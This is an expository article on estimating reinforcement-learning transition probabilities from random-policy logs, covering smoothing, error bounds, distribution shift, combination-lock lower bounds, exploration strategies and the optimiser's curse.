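# Estimating an environment's transition probabilities from random-policy logs, and what happens when the trained policy leaves those logs

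## How a transition table is counted from recorded episodes

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with choosing actions in sequence. An agent, such as a robot controller, a game-playing program or a cooling plant's control software, observes its situation, acts, receives a numerical reward and faces a new situation. The learning algorithm searches for a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible over time. Testing rules on the real system is often slow, expensive or dangerous. A common substitute is to record the system under a simple rule, often a random one, and estimate from the recordings how likely each situation is to follow each action. The agent is then trained in a simulator built on those estimates. But the trained agent acts differently from the rule that produced the recordings. It reaches situations that the recordings hardly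 contain, where the simulator's estimates are little better than guesses, and it may then perform much worse in the real system than it did in training.

The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) defines an MDP by a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s'|s,a) that state s' follows when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a distribution over starting states. "Markov" means that the next state is assumed to depend only on the current state and action. In a toy example, a waterworks pump is good, worn or failed each morning, and the operator can run, service or replace it. Its transition table has nine rows, one for each state-action pair, and each row holds three probabilities that sum to 1.

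A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It may be deterministic (always service a worn pump) or choose at random. An episode is one run of the system from a starting state until it stops or someone resets it. The return of an episode is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t so that later rewards count for less. The value of a policy is its expected return. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no policy can have a value above 1/(1−γ). This bound is called the effective horizon because it is roughly the number of steps ahead over which reward counts, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9 and 100 steps for γ = 0.99. If an episode ends after each step with probability 1−γ, it lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average, and Agarwal and colleagues note that its undiscounted reward total is an unbiased estimate of the discounted value.

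Often the agent cannot see the state. The operator may have only a vibration reading, which tends to be higher when the pump is worn. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, covers this case by adding an observation table, which gives the probability of each reading in each hidden state. The policy then has to work from the history of readings. If the recordings leave out the state, transitions cannot be counted directly, and some of the resulting errors do not shrink no matter how many episodes are added.

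### Why record first and train afterwards

Training by trial and error takes many episodes, most of them run under policies that are still bad. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, list clinical trials, autonomous systems and online advertising as fields in which data are expensive, slow to gather or risky to obtain. In a simulator, a bad policy does no damage and an episode takes only computing time. The learned model can also be reused. If the price of a new pump goes up, the reward changes but the transition table does not, so one can retrain the policy without collecting new data.

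Institutional requirements can also rule out a learner that changes its behaviour as the data come in. Xiao, Lee and colleagues (2021) observe in *The Curse of Passive Data Collection in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that in healthcare, education or autonomous driving, the people responsible may need to approve the way of acting before data collection begins. The policy that chose the actions in the recorded episodes is the logging policy, and the recordings together are the log.

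### Counting

For the purpose of estimation a log is a long list of transitions, each consisting of a state, an action and the state that followed. Let N(s,a,s') be the number of times that s' followed action a in state s, and N(s,a) the number of times that the action occurred in that state at all. The estimated probability is the fraction

P̂(s'|s,a) = N(s,a,s') / N(s,a).

All episodes go into the same tally, so K episodes of T steps supply KT transitions. Suppose the log contains 40 mornings on which the operator ran a worn pump. The pump was still worn the next day in 32 cases and had failed in 8. The estimated probabilities in that row are then 0.8 for worn and 0.2 for failed. Another 40 mornings would give slightly different fractions. The typical size of that variation, called the standard error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 40), or about 0.063. A true failure probability between about 0.08 and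 0.32 would be compatible with these data.

These fractions are also the maximum-likelihood estimate of P, the table under which the recorded log is most probable. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2025) proves this for any logging policy, including one whose choices depend on the whole past. The probability of a log is the product of the logging policy's action probabilities and the system's transition probabilities. The action probabilities do not contain P, so they drop out when one maximises over P, and the logging policy does not need to be known. Taking logarithms leaves the sum of N(s,a,s') · log P(s'|s,a) over all triples (s,a,s'), which the fractions maximise under the constraint that each row sums to 1.

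### Rows with two tries, and rows with none

Suppose the operator serviced a worn pump only twice, and it was good the next morning both times. The counted row then gives "good" a probability of 1. If servicing actually fails one time in five, there is a 0.64 probability that both tries succeed and the failure is missing from the simulator. An agent trained in that simulator would never see servicing fail, however often it tried. The estimated standard error wouldn't reveal the problem, because the formula returns zero for estimates of 1 and 0, while the true standard error is about 0.28.

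For an action with no tries the fraction is 0/0, so whoever builds the model has to choose how to fill the row. Conventions differ. Xiao and colleagues fill it with zeros, so that the action earns its immediate reward and nothing afterwards. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives every next state the same probability. *On the Sample Complexity of Vanilla Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes a state with no recorded transitions lead back to itself. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes R-MAX, an algorithm for agents that explore the live system. R-MAX also keeps the state unchanged, but assigns the highest possible reward until the state-action pair has had enough visits. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 1, this gives replacing a worn pump a value of 10, the maximum possible, so the agent will try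 it. That is sensible when the agent can learn from the attempt, but with a fixed log no attempt ever corrects the default, and the agent keeps preferring an action that has no data.

For a particular pump, the choice of default can easily determine which action comes out best. Xiao and colleagues remark that replacing their zeros with a uniform row changes only a constant factor in their guarantee, but that guarantee is for the worst case over all MDPs, with a log of uniformly random actions.

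A more systematic treatment starts each row from a prior. The usual choice is the Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over rows of probabilities, with a positive parameter α(s') for each next state. Data update it by simple addition: the parameter for s' becomes α(s') + N(s,a,s'). With α₀ for the sum of the original parameters, the average row is then

(N(s,a,s') + α(s')) / (N(s,a) + α₀).

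The parameters are called pseudo-counts because they act like imaginary observations. Without prior knowledge, one pseudo-count per next state is a common choice, according to *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026). The following table shows the effect of this choice for the worn pump (each cell lists good / worn / failed).

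| Action | Recorded outcomes | Counted row | Smoothed row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run | 0 / 32 / 8 | 0 / 0.80 / 0.20 | 0.02 / 0.77 / 0.21 |
| Service | 2 / 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 / 0 | 0.60 / 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Replace | 0 / 0 / 0 | undefined | 0.33 / 0.33 / 0.33 |

The smoothed row is a weighted average of the counted row and the prior, with weights N/(N+α₀) and α₀/(N+α₀), as a lemma in *EUBRL* (2025) shows. The data get 93% of the weight in the first row of the table and 40% in the second. Smoothing removes the false certainty about servicing, but it adds no information about replacing, and it gives worn pumps a daily probability of about 1 in 43 of recovering without repair.

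The side effects get worse in large problems. Only a few next states are possible from most states, and *Model-Based Bayesian Exploration* (2013) warns that a Dirichlet prior can then need many examples before it treats the rest as highly unlikely. With 1,000 states and one pseudo-count for each, 40 observations carry less than 4% of the weight, and an outcome that occurred 32 times out of 40 receives a probability of 0.03. Smaller pseudo-counts reduce this effect. *OPSRL-SSP* (2026) allows pseudo-counts of zero, which keep a next state's probability at zero until it appears in the data. Rare outcomes can then vanish from the simulator, as they do with raw counts.

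### How far off a row can be

The usual measure of a row's error is the L1 error, the sum over next states of the absolute differences between estimated and true probabilities. *What Are the Odds?* (2024) restates a standard bound due to Weissman and colleagues. For a row with k possible next states and N independent samples, with probability at least 1−δ,

L1 error ≤ √( 2 · (ln(2^k − 2) + ln(1/δ)) / N ).

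For the pump, with k = 3 and δ = 0.05, the bound after 40 tries is 0.49. An error in one entry must be offset elsewhere in the row, so no single probability is off by more than half the bound. After two tries the bound is 2.19, which rules nothing out because two rows can never differ by more than 2. Getting the bound down to 0.1 takes 958 tries, or about 139,000 if there are 1,000 possible next states. Halving the error takes four times as many tries, and the number of tries needed for a fixed accuracy grows roughly in proportion to the number of possible next states.

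The bound is conservative because it has to hold for every possible row, so the standard error of 0.063 is a better guide to the well-sampled row above. The bound also assumes a fixed number of independent samples, but in a log the number of visits to a pair depends on how the episodes went. For long logs, Su and colleagues show that the error multiplied by √N(s,a) approaches a normal distribution with the same covariance that independent draws would give, provided that the log keeps returning to every pair often enough and that the influence of the past fades.

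Uncertainty can also be estimated by simulation. *Model-based Bootstrap of Controlled Markov Chains* (Su, Banerjee and Klabjan, 2026) generates artificial logs from the estimated table, recounts the transitions in each one and measures the spread of the results. On RiverSwim, a small test problem, its 90% intervals contained a policy's true value in roughly 87 to 94% of repetitions when the data were reasonably plentiful. The method would fail on the row for servicing, because a table that gives success probability 1 can generate only successes, so the artificial logs would wrongly show no uncertainty about that probability.

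### The plug-in method

Once the table is complete, the simplest course is to treat it as true and compute the best policy for it. This is the plug-in method. The computation can use value iteration, which begins with any guess Q(s,a) at the best return obtainable after taking action a in state s, and then repeatedly replaces it by

r(s,a) + γ · Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · max Q(s',a'),

where the sum runs over next states s' and the maximum over next actions a'. Each pass multiplies the remaining error by γ or less. The trained policy takes, in every state, the action with the highest Q. In problems too large for a table, people usually fit a function in its place and train a neural network on simulated episodes, but the logic is the same.

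The formula uses P̂ but not the counts N, so a row estimated from two tries counts as much as a row estimated from four thousand. Agarwal and colleagues show that if every row has an L1 error of at most ε, the value of any policy in the learned model lies within γε/(1−γ)² of its value in the real system. For ε = 0.01, this bound is 0.9 out of a maximum value of 10 when γ = 0.9, and 99 out of a maximum of 100 when γ = 0.99. The bound grows with the square of the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), so agents that plan further ahead need much more accurate tables.

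These are worst cases, and the same book proves that one can find a near-optimal policy from far fewer samples than an accurate table would require. That result assumes that one can query the true system for any state and action, and it draws the same number of samples for each pair, whereas a log seldom covers the pairs so evenly.

### Who acted, and where the trained policy goes

When the state is fully visible, the true table does not depend on who acts. A worn pump that someone runs fails with probability 0.2, whether a coin, a manual or a trained agent made the choice. What the logging policy does determine is how many visits each row receives. The usual way to describe this is the visit frequency of a policy π,

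d(s,a) = (1−γ) · Σ γ^t · Pr(the agent is in s and takes a at step t),

with the sum over all steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The frequencies add up to 1 over all pairs, and the value of the policy is the average reward under them, multiplied by the effective horizon.

Suppose that running a good pump leaves it good with probability 0.9 and worn with probability 0.1, that a failed pump stays failed when it is run, and that servicing always restores a worn pump. The pump starts out good, and γ = 0.9. A policy that always runs the pump spends 53% of its visits on a good pump, 17% on a worn one and 30% on a failed one. A policy that services the pump whenever it is worn spends 92% of its visits running a good pump, 8% servicing a worn one and none on a failed one. A log made by the first policy contains no examples of servicing, the action that makes the second policy better.

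Distribution shift is the difference between the states and actions that the logging policy visited and those that the trained policy visits. Coverage is how often the log contains the state-action pairs that a given policy would visit. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) treats the shift as the key challenge of learning from fixed data. The shift arises partly because training succeeds. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021) cites an algorithm that trained an agent to run using only a random policy's transitions, and such an agent naturally spends its time in situations that are rare in the data. The paper adds that an agent strays outside its data more easily when the data come from one narrow policy.

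In a log of 10,000 steps, a state-action pair that makes up a tenth of the log has about 1,000 visits, and an estimate of 0.8 in its row has a standard error of 0.013. If the pair makes up a thousandth of the log, the standard error is 0.13. Su and colleagues show that in long logs the logging policy affects a row's precision only through how many times its pair was visited. They also show that if the policy tries an action so rarely over time that the probabilities of trying it add up to a finite number, even in an endless log, then for some systems no estimation method can drive the error to zero. For example, an operator who services a worn pump with probability 1/i² on day i will service it fewer than twice on average, even if the log never ends.

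### Random and scripted logging

A random logging policy chooses actions without regard to the state, usually picking each of the A available actions with probability 1/A at every step. The log therefore eventually contains every action in every state the policy keeps reaching. A scripted policy follows a rule or sequence written beforehand, such as "run the pump until it fails, then replace it". That script never services a worn pump, so the table's row for that state and action stays empty.

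Xiao and colleagues prove that uniformly random actions are the best choice in the worst case if the designer knows nothing about the system. Their lower bound on the number of episodes needed is a product with one factor per state, 1/π(a|s), where a is the action that the logging policy π chooses least often in state s. The factor is 3 when three actions are equally likely, 20 when the least likely action is chosen one time in twenty, and infinite when a script leaves an action out.

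Counts from a fixed sequence of actions can still converge to the true table. Su and colleagues give the example of a deterministic schedule in which every action keeps recurring; the counts converge if each state has some chance of following every state and action. If a log's origin is unclear, one can check it by dividing N(s,a) by the total number of visits to s, which estimates the logging policy's probability of choosing a in s. A zero means the log has no data on that action in that state.

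A random policy spreads its tries evenly over the actions in each state it reaches, but it may reach few states. Agarwal and colleagues caution that random behavior gathers information too slowly, and the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially with the length of the action sequence that leads to an important state. A script written by someone who knows the system may reach that state every time. For example, a technician's start-up procedure brings a plant to full load in every episode, while random switch settings might never do so. However, the procedure's log contains only one action for each state along the way.

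## A combination lock: why random actions can miss what matters

In reinforcement learning, a combination lock is a chain of states in which one action at each position moves the agent forward and every other action makes the attempt fail. For example, a lock might have ten positions and four actions. A wrong action sends the agent to a dead end, where it stays until the episode ends, and the agent is rewarded only for taking the right action at the tenth position. Xiao and colleagues build their main result on this problem, which they take from a 1991 paper by Steven Whitehead.

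An agent that acts at random picks the right action one time in four, so it opens the lock about once in 4^10 = 1,048,576 episodes. A log of 100,000 random episodes would contain, on average:

| Position | Visits | Tries of the right action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| 2 | 25,000 | 6,250 |
| 4 | 1,563 | 391 |
| 6 | 98 | 24 |
| 8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first rows of the transition table are then very accurate, while the last ones are nearly or completely empty. The log has a 91% chance of containing no openings, and it would take about 3.1 million episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing one. A lock that sends the agent back to the start after a mistake is no easier, since random play takes about 1.4 million steps on average to open it.

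The default used to fill the empty rows then determines whether the agent tries to walk down the chain, since the logs contain no evidence for or against a reward at the end.

### How many episodes any method needs

A cleverer learning method can't make up for the missing data. Xiao and colleagues consider a designer who must fix the logging policy before seeing the system, which they call passive data collection. The designer wants, with probability at least 1−δ, a policy whose value is within ε of the best possible. For episodes of H steps in a system with S states and A actions, they prove that every method needs on the order of

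A^min(S−1, H) · ln(1/δ) / ε²

episodes on some system, even with the best logging policy. The exponent is the length of the longest lock that fits. One state serves as the dead end, which leaves S−1 for the chain, and an agent with H steps can't get past H positions.

The proof uses two locks that differ only in the average reward for the last correct action, which is 2ε in the first lock and −2ε in the second. The reward has a standard deviation of 1 in both. The best policy opens the first lock, for a value of 2ε, and leaves the second shut, for a value of 0. Suppose a method returns a policy that opens the lock with probability q. That policy falls short of the best value by 2ε(1−q) on the first lock and by 2εq on the second, and at least one of these shortfalls is ε or more. To succeed on both, the method has to work out from the log which lock it has.

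Only visits to the last state-action pair help with that. Each one adds (4ε)²/2 = 8ε² to the relative entropy between the two possible logs, a standard measure of how easily one can tell two distributions apart. The proof makes the combination out of the actions that the logging policy chooses least often, and each of these has a probability of at most 1/A. A log of m episodes therefore contains at most m/A^H visits to the last pair on average. By an inequality due to Bretagnolle and Huber, the method then fails on one of the two locks with probability at least ¼ · exp(−8mε²/A^H). Getting this below δ requires

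m > A^H · ln(1/(4δ)) / (8ε²).

For the ten-position lock with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about 21 million episodes. Xiao and colleagues point out that random transitions can replace random rewards, so the unknown number could instead be the probability that the last action leads to a prize.

With discounting, the horizon in the exponent is roughly the number of steps it takes a reward of 1 to shrink to 2ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the exponent can reach 16, and 4^16 is about 4.3 billion. If the goal is the average reward over an endless run, no finite number of episodes is enough, because a lock can contain a step with an arbitrarily small chance of success, and an agent that keeps trying will still get through and collect the reward forever.

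### Better logging policies and good starting points

The same construction underlies the earlier result that uniformly random actions are the best worst-case choice for a designer who knows nothing about the system. Suppose a logging policy picks one action 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. If the lock's combination uses only those other three actions, the policy opens it once in 10 billion episodes. If the 70% action were correct at every position, the same policy would open the lock about once in 35 episodes. People who log real systems often have some knowledge of which actions are likely to be correct.

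Even starting from a logging policy that is already good does not help. In both locks of the proof, a policy that almost never reaches the end earns about 0, which is within 2ε of the best value. Reducing that gap to ε still takes the full exponential number of episodes, because the policy can score well without ever trying the action that matters. The result would be different if the policy already passed through the important states and only made mistakes there. Xiao and colleagues observe that promising results on benchmarks for learning from fixed data almost always use logs from a noisy version of a near-optimal policy. They consider such data collection unrealistic and warn that it steers research towards methods that rely on it.

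The lower bound still holds when we fit a function instead of a table, with the number of features replacing the number of states. This is true even if the value of every policy is an exact linear function of those features.

### Coverage as a ratio

The plug-in method comes fairly close to this limit. For uniformly random logging, Xiao and colleagues give an upper bound of roughly

S³ · A^(min(H,S)+2) · ln(1/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²)

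episodes to get within 4ε of the best value, leaving out logarithmic factors. H is again a cut-off set by the discounting. They derive the same bound for a pessimistic method, which lowers the value of poorly sampled actions.

The main step compares two policies by P_t(s,a), the probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t, counting from 0. Xiao and colleagues state that this probability is at most A^min(t+1,S) times as high under any other policy as under the uniform one. The t+1 part follows from considering each path separately. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities, which are the same for both policies, and t+1 action probabilities. Each action probability is 1/A under the uniform policy and at most 1 under the other, so no path can be more than A^(t+1) times as likely. In the lock, the last action comes at t = 9 and the ratio is exactly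 4^10.

The S part does not hold in general. Its proof assumes that choosing actions uniformly at random is equivalent to drawing one deterministic policy at random and following it for the whole episode, which is wrong if states can recur. Suppose that one of four actions keeps a machine running and the other three shut it down for good. A policy that always picks the first action is certain to keep the machine running through the sixth step, while a random policy does so with probability 1/4^6. The ratio is 4,096, but the bound allows at most 16 for a system with two states. The exponent in the upper bound is therefore guaranteed only for horizons no longer than the number of states. The proof of the lower bound does not use this assumption.

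Recurring states can also make a lock harder to open. If the right action works only one time in ten and otherwise leaves the agent where it is, random play gets past each position with probability 1/31 instead of 1/4. A policy that knows the combination needs about 100 steps to open this lock, while random play opens it about once in 8 × 10^14 episodes.

The concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio, over all states, actions and steps, of a policy's visit probability to the log's. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, distinguishes two conditions on it. All-policy coverage requires the coefficient to stay below some constant for every policy, while single-policy coverage requires this only for one policy of interest, such as the best one. Suppose half the episodes in a log follow the correct combination and the other half are random. The coefficient is below 2 for the policy that opens the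 lock, but about 2.1 million over all policies, because some policy always reaches the tenth position and then takes a wrong action, which almost never happens in the log.

The smaller number is the one that matters for learning to open the lock. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this number can't be computed exactly from the data because it depends on the unknown optimal policy. Someone who receives a log usually has to judge its coverage from what they know about how it was collected.

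*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that a related quantity, coverability, is the best concentrability any data distribution could achieve. In the lock it is only 8, because at any step the agent can be in just two places, the current position or the dead end, with four actions in each. A log spread evenly over these eight state-action pairs would cover every policy, but under uniformly random play almost all visits are to the dead end.

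### Choosing the data while collecting it

Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, consider three ways of getting data: sampling any state-action pair on request, interacting with the system and adapting along the way, and learning from a fixed log. They report that methods that estimate a model and then plan with it can reach the statistical optimum in all three. The lock therefore requires an exponential amount of data because of how the data is collected, not because the model is estimated by counting transitions.

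With sampling on request, one can place the agent at the tenth position and try each action. The total number of samples Xiao and colleagues require is about S·A / ((1−γ)³ε²), again omitting logarithmic factors, which has no exponential term. This kind of access is realistic mainly when a suitable simulator already exists, because few real systems can be started from any chosen state.

An agent that adapts its actions to what it has seen can do almost as well without that access. It tries the four actions at the first position, finds which one leads to the next, then repeats that action in later episodes while it tries the four actions at the second position, and so on. After at most 40 episodes, it knows the way through all ten positions. It uses any further episodes to measure the noisy reward at the end.

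Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a general procedure that does not need to know the task's reward in advance:

1. For each state and each step, invent a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step, and run a standard exploring algorithm on it. This produces policies that are good at getting there.
2. Change these policies so that they choose uniformly among the actions once they arrive.
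3. Record new episodes, drawing a policy at random from the whole collection each time.
4. Count the transitions and compute a policy for whatever reward someone later supplies.

The procedure ignores states that every policy has at most a tiny probability of reaching, because they hardly affect any policy's value. For all other states, the concentrability of the recorded data is at most 2SAH. For the lock, which has 11 states, this bound is 880, compared with a concentrability of 1,048,576 for random play.

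The number of episodes grows as H⁵S²A/ε², plus a term that matters less as ε gets small. Jin and colleagues also prove that about H²S²A/ε² episodes are needed if the data must work for every possible reward, which is S times as many as for a single known reward. These guarantees are loose for small problems. At ε = 0.1, the leading term is about 4.8 billion episodes for the ten-position lock, far more than random play would need. But adding ten more positions multiplies this term by only about 117, while it multiplies the number of episodes random play needs by another million.

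One can also change the logging policy a few times, a middle ground between a fixed log and full adaptation. *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that about H rounds of logging are necessary and sufficient, up to logarithmic factors, when the transition probabilities are linear in known features. *Near-Optimal Deployment Efficiency in Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) shows that H rounds suffice when the reward is unknown.

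A short lock takes even fewer rounds when each round is large. In 10,000 random episodes, the agent gets through the first five positions about ten times, which reveals the first half of the combination. In a second batch of 10,000, the agent can start with those five actions and continue at random, which will open the lock about ten times. Random play alone would need over 10 million episodes to do that. The second batch helps because it starts further down the chain, regardless of the reward earned so far, so this is consistent with the result about good starting policies. Where someone has to approve every logging policy, they may accept two policies but not continuous adaptation.

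### When the worst case matters, and what a rough simulator can add

Xiao and colleagues stress that learning from a passive log is tractable if the number of states or the horizon is fixed. The waterworks pump has three states and three actions, so the exponential factor in the lower bound is at most 3² = 9. Many systems also aren't structured like a lock. In linear systems, for example, random inputs can be enough, as the data-centre case shows. Other systems are harder, and ten days of random play were not enough for the network simulator CyGIL.

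An existing simulator can help even if it is wrong about the task itself. *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studies a two-action lock in which the simulator matches the real system until just before the end. Because of the error there, the best policy in the simulator takes the wrong action at every position. Running that policy in the real system with some random actions mixed in takes on the order of 2^H episodes to learn anything better. Instead, one can use the simulator to train policies that reach many states, then run those policies in the real system to collect data. They reach the end because the simulator is accurate along the chain, and the data they collect there can be used to estimate the final row correctly.

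The method still uses random actions. Small errors in the simulator can make an exploratory policy narrowly miss the states that matter, but Wagenmaker and colleagues show that it still gets within a logarithmic number of steps of them. Random actions can cover so few steps with only a polynomial number of samples.

The guarantee requires a very accurate simulator. For this lock, no row may be off by more than 1/(8192·H) in total variation distance (half the L1 error), or about 0.000012 when H = 10. Another bound in the same paper shows that, at that accuracy, directly transferring the simulator's best policy loses at most 0.0024 in value. The theorem therefore matters mostly to someone who needs a smaller loss.

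The experiments are stronger practical evidence because their simulators were visibly wrong. In one, a robot arm had to push a puck to the edge of a table. Policies trained in simulation failed on the real arm. Further training on the arm failed in all six runs when the transferred policy collected the data, but succeeded in all six when 15 exploratory policies from the same simulator collected it.

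These were physics simulators, which, unlike a table counted from random play, contain information about states that no one has recorded. For the ten-position lock, a model based on 10,000 random episodes can guide an agent through the first five or six positions, and new data has to be collected from that point.

More recent work tries to collect that new data where the model's errors would do the most damage. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) treats the model's error as a reward and trains a policy to maximize it. This policy finds the places where an agent could gain most from the simulator's mistakes, and the method gathers more data there. On continuous-control benchmarks, policies trained only in the resulting simulators came close to the best achievable performance in the target environment. The method requires being able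 to choose where to sample, and the paper leaves cases where this isn't possible to future work.

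## Small random decision problems: how errors in the table mislead the optimiser

A random log is little help in the combination lock because random actions almost never reach the states that matter. Even when random actions reach every state, a table estimated from counts can mislead an agent if each row has only a few samples. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, studied this on 1,000 randomly generated MDPs with ten states and two actions each. For every state-action pair, they picked five possible next states and set their probabilities by drawing five random numbers between 0 and 1 and scaling them to sum to 1. The average rewards were also random numbers between 0 and 1. The true discount factor was 0.99, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 steps.

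The logs contained 5, 10, 20 or 50 episodes of ten steps, each with a random starting state and uniformly random actions. With 20 state-action pairs, each pair was visited between 2.5 and 25 times on average. Jiang and colleagues drew 1,000 logs of each size for every MDP and counted the transitions. They gave unvisited pairs equal probabilities for all next states and a reward of 0.5. They then computed the best policy for the table, as in the plug-in method, but with discount factors ranging from 0 to 0.99. They evaluated every policy in the true MDP with a discount factor of 0.99.

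The best discount factor for planning was far below the true one. It averaged between about 0.4 and 0.65, an effective horizon of less than three steps. It rose as the logs got longer, both on average and in almost all of the 1,000 MDPs individually.

Jiang and colleagues also compared each policy's value in the learned model with its value in the true MDP, this time with 2 to 20 samples for each state-action pair. As the planning discount factor approached 0.99, the value kept rising in the learned model, but in the true MDP it rose at first and then fell. Planning further ahead was therefore fitting the policy to random errors in the sample.

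The losses were small, at most about 4 points on values of 70 to 80, because every action in these MDPs scatters the agent over five states and the effects of a bad move soon fade. A short horizon can reduce the return much more in other problems. Suppose the ten-position lock gave a reward of 0.01 for a wrong first action and 1 for opening it. A planner with a discount factor below about 0.6 would take the 0.01, even with a perfect table.

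### Why the best-looking option disappoints

An optimiser picks the option with the highest estimate, which is often an overestimate. Suppose a state offers ten actions, each with a true success probability of 0.5, and the log contains ten tries of each. Each action's observed success rate is an unbiased estimate, but the highest of the ten rates is about 0.74 on average. In 43% of such logs, at least one action succeeds eight or more times. An agent trained on one of those logs would choose an action with an estimated success rate of at least 80% and a true rate of 50%.

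A trained policy makes a choice like this in every state. If every state offers ten such actions, a success earns 1, and the choice of action does not affect the next state, every policy is worth 5 at γ = 0.9. In the learned model, the best policy would be worth about 7.4.

Uneven coverage of the actions makes errors in the table more misleading. Suppose nine actions have a success probability of 0.5 and 1,000 tries each, while a tenth has a success probability of 0.3 and only two tries. Both tries succeed in 9% of logs, and the table then gives the worst action an estimated success probability of 1. More data on the other nine actions would not prevent this.

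James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. Let a be the option with the highest estimate and b the option with the highest true value. The estimate for a is at least as high as the estimate for b, while the true value of a is no higher than that of b. So in every sample, the error for a, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as large as the error for b. The error for b averages zero because its estimate is unbiased and b does not depend on the sample, so the error for a averages zero or more.

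When options are equally good and their estimates are independent and normally distributed, the option with the highest estimate is overestimated by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten. In the example above, one standard deviation is 0.158, which gives the figure of 0.74. The overestimate is smaller if some options are clearly better than others. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives 0.54 standard deviations for three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, replacing the original paper's figure of 0.22.

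The effect is also smaller when all options share the same errors, because these raise or lower every estimate together. Policies that pass through the same rows of a table share some of their errors. But even an MDP with ten states and two actions has 2^10 = 1,024 deterministic policies to choose from.

Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. This removes the curse if the prior is right, but Ben-Haim points out that the right prior is hard to know. For the ten actions, adding one pseudo-count for success and one for failure lowers the highest estimate only from 0.74 to 0.70. That prior treats all success probabilities between 0 and 1 as equally likely, whereas the true ones are all 0.5.

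### The same bias in a company's records

In *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* (2007), Mannor, Simester and colleagues measured the effect with data from a mail-order clothing company. Every two to three weeks the company decided which customers to send a catalogue. The state was one of 64 customer types, defined by how recently a customer had bought something, how many items and at what average price. The data covered 1.72 million customers and 164 million transitions. Mannor and colleagues treated the table counted from all the transitions as the truth, and checked what someone with a small part of the data would have concluded.

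For the company's existing mailing policy, the small samples gave almost unbiased values, averaging $28.65 over 250 subsamples against a true value of $28.54. But when the policy was optimised on 1% of the data, or about 1.6 million transitions, the learned model overestimated the new policy's value by an average of 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. That is about $2.12, while the best possible policy improves on the existing one by only $5.05. With 20% of the data, the bias was about 1.6%.

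Splitting the log can remove this bias. Mannor and colleagues train the policy on one part, estimate a second table from the other, and use that table to evaluate the policy. The second table also has errors, but they did not influence the choice of policy. This corrects the estimated value but does not improve the policy, which was still 0.9% worse than the optimum with 20% of the data.

Mannor and colleagues assume that the data contain every action in every state. If the logging policy never took some action in some state, the held-out data lack it too, and the evaluation depends on whichever default fills that row of the table.

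### Why a shorter horizon helped

In the random MDPs, the reward noise had a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a few visits were enough to measure a reward but not to estimate five transition probabilities. A lower discount factor makes the plan depend more on the rewards and less on the transitions.

This amounts to a form of smoothing. Suppose we blend every estimated row with a uniform row, which gets weight w. Writing V(s') for the highest Q in state s', the value-iteration formula becomes

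r(s,a) + γ(1−w) · Σ P̂(s'|s,a) · V(s') + γw · (average of V over all states).

The last term is the same for every state and action, so it does not affect which action is best. The best policy for the blended table at discount factor γ is therefore the best policy for the original table at γ(1−w). Planning with a discount factor of 0.6 instead of 0.99 has the same effect as replacing 39% of every row with a uniform row.

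Pseudo-counts matter less as a row's visits accumulate, but a lower discount factor smooths a row with a thousand visits as heavily as a row with two. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) addresses this by choosing a separate planning horizon for each state, based on the accumulated model error around it.

Jiang and colleagues explain their result by counting the policies that would be optimal under at least one possible transition table, with the rewards held fixed. With γ = 0 there is only one, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward (assuming no ties). The set grows with γ, and for γ close enough to 1 it contains at least A^(S−2) policies, or 256 of the 1,024 in their experiment. With more candidates, sampling errors can more easily make a bad policy look best.

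They turn this into a bound on the loss from planning with discount factor γ when the true one is γ*. For rewards between 0 and 1 and n samples of each pair, with probability at least 1−p,

loss ≤ [1/(1−γ*) − 1/(1−γ)] + 2/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2·S·A·M/p) / (2n) ),

where M is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The first term covers reward beyond the planner's horizon, and shrinks as γ increases. The second covers sampling error, and grows with γ. The bound explains why a middle value can be best but is too loose for choosing one. With γ* = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the first term alone is 90, and no policy can lose more than 100.

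One can choose the discount factor by cross-validation. Jiang and colleagues divided the transitions into three parts, planned with a table built from the counts in two of them, and evaluated the policy in a table built from the third, with each part held out in turn. On 10,000 random MDPs, this did nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every log size.

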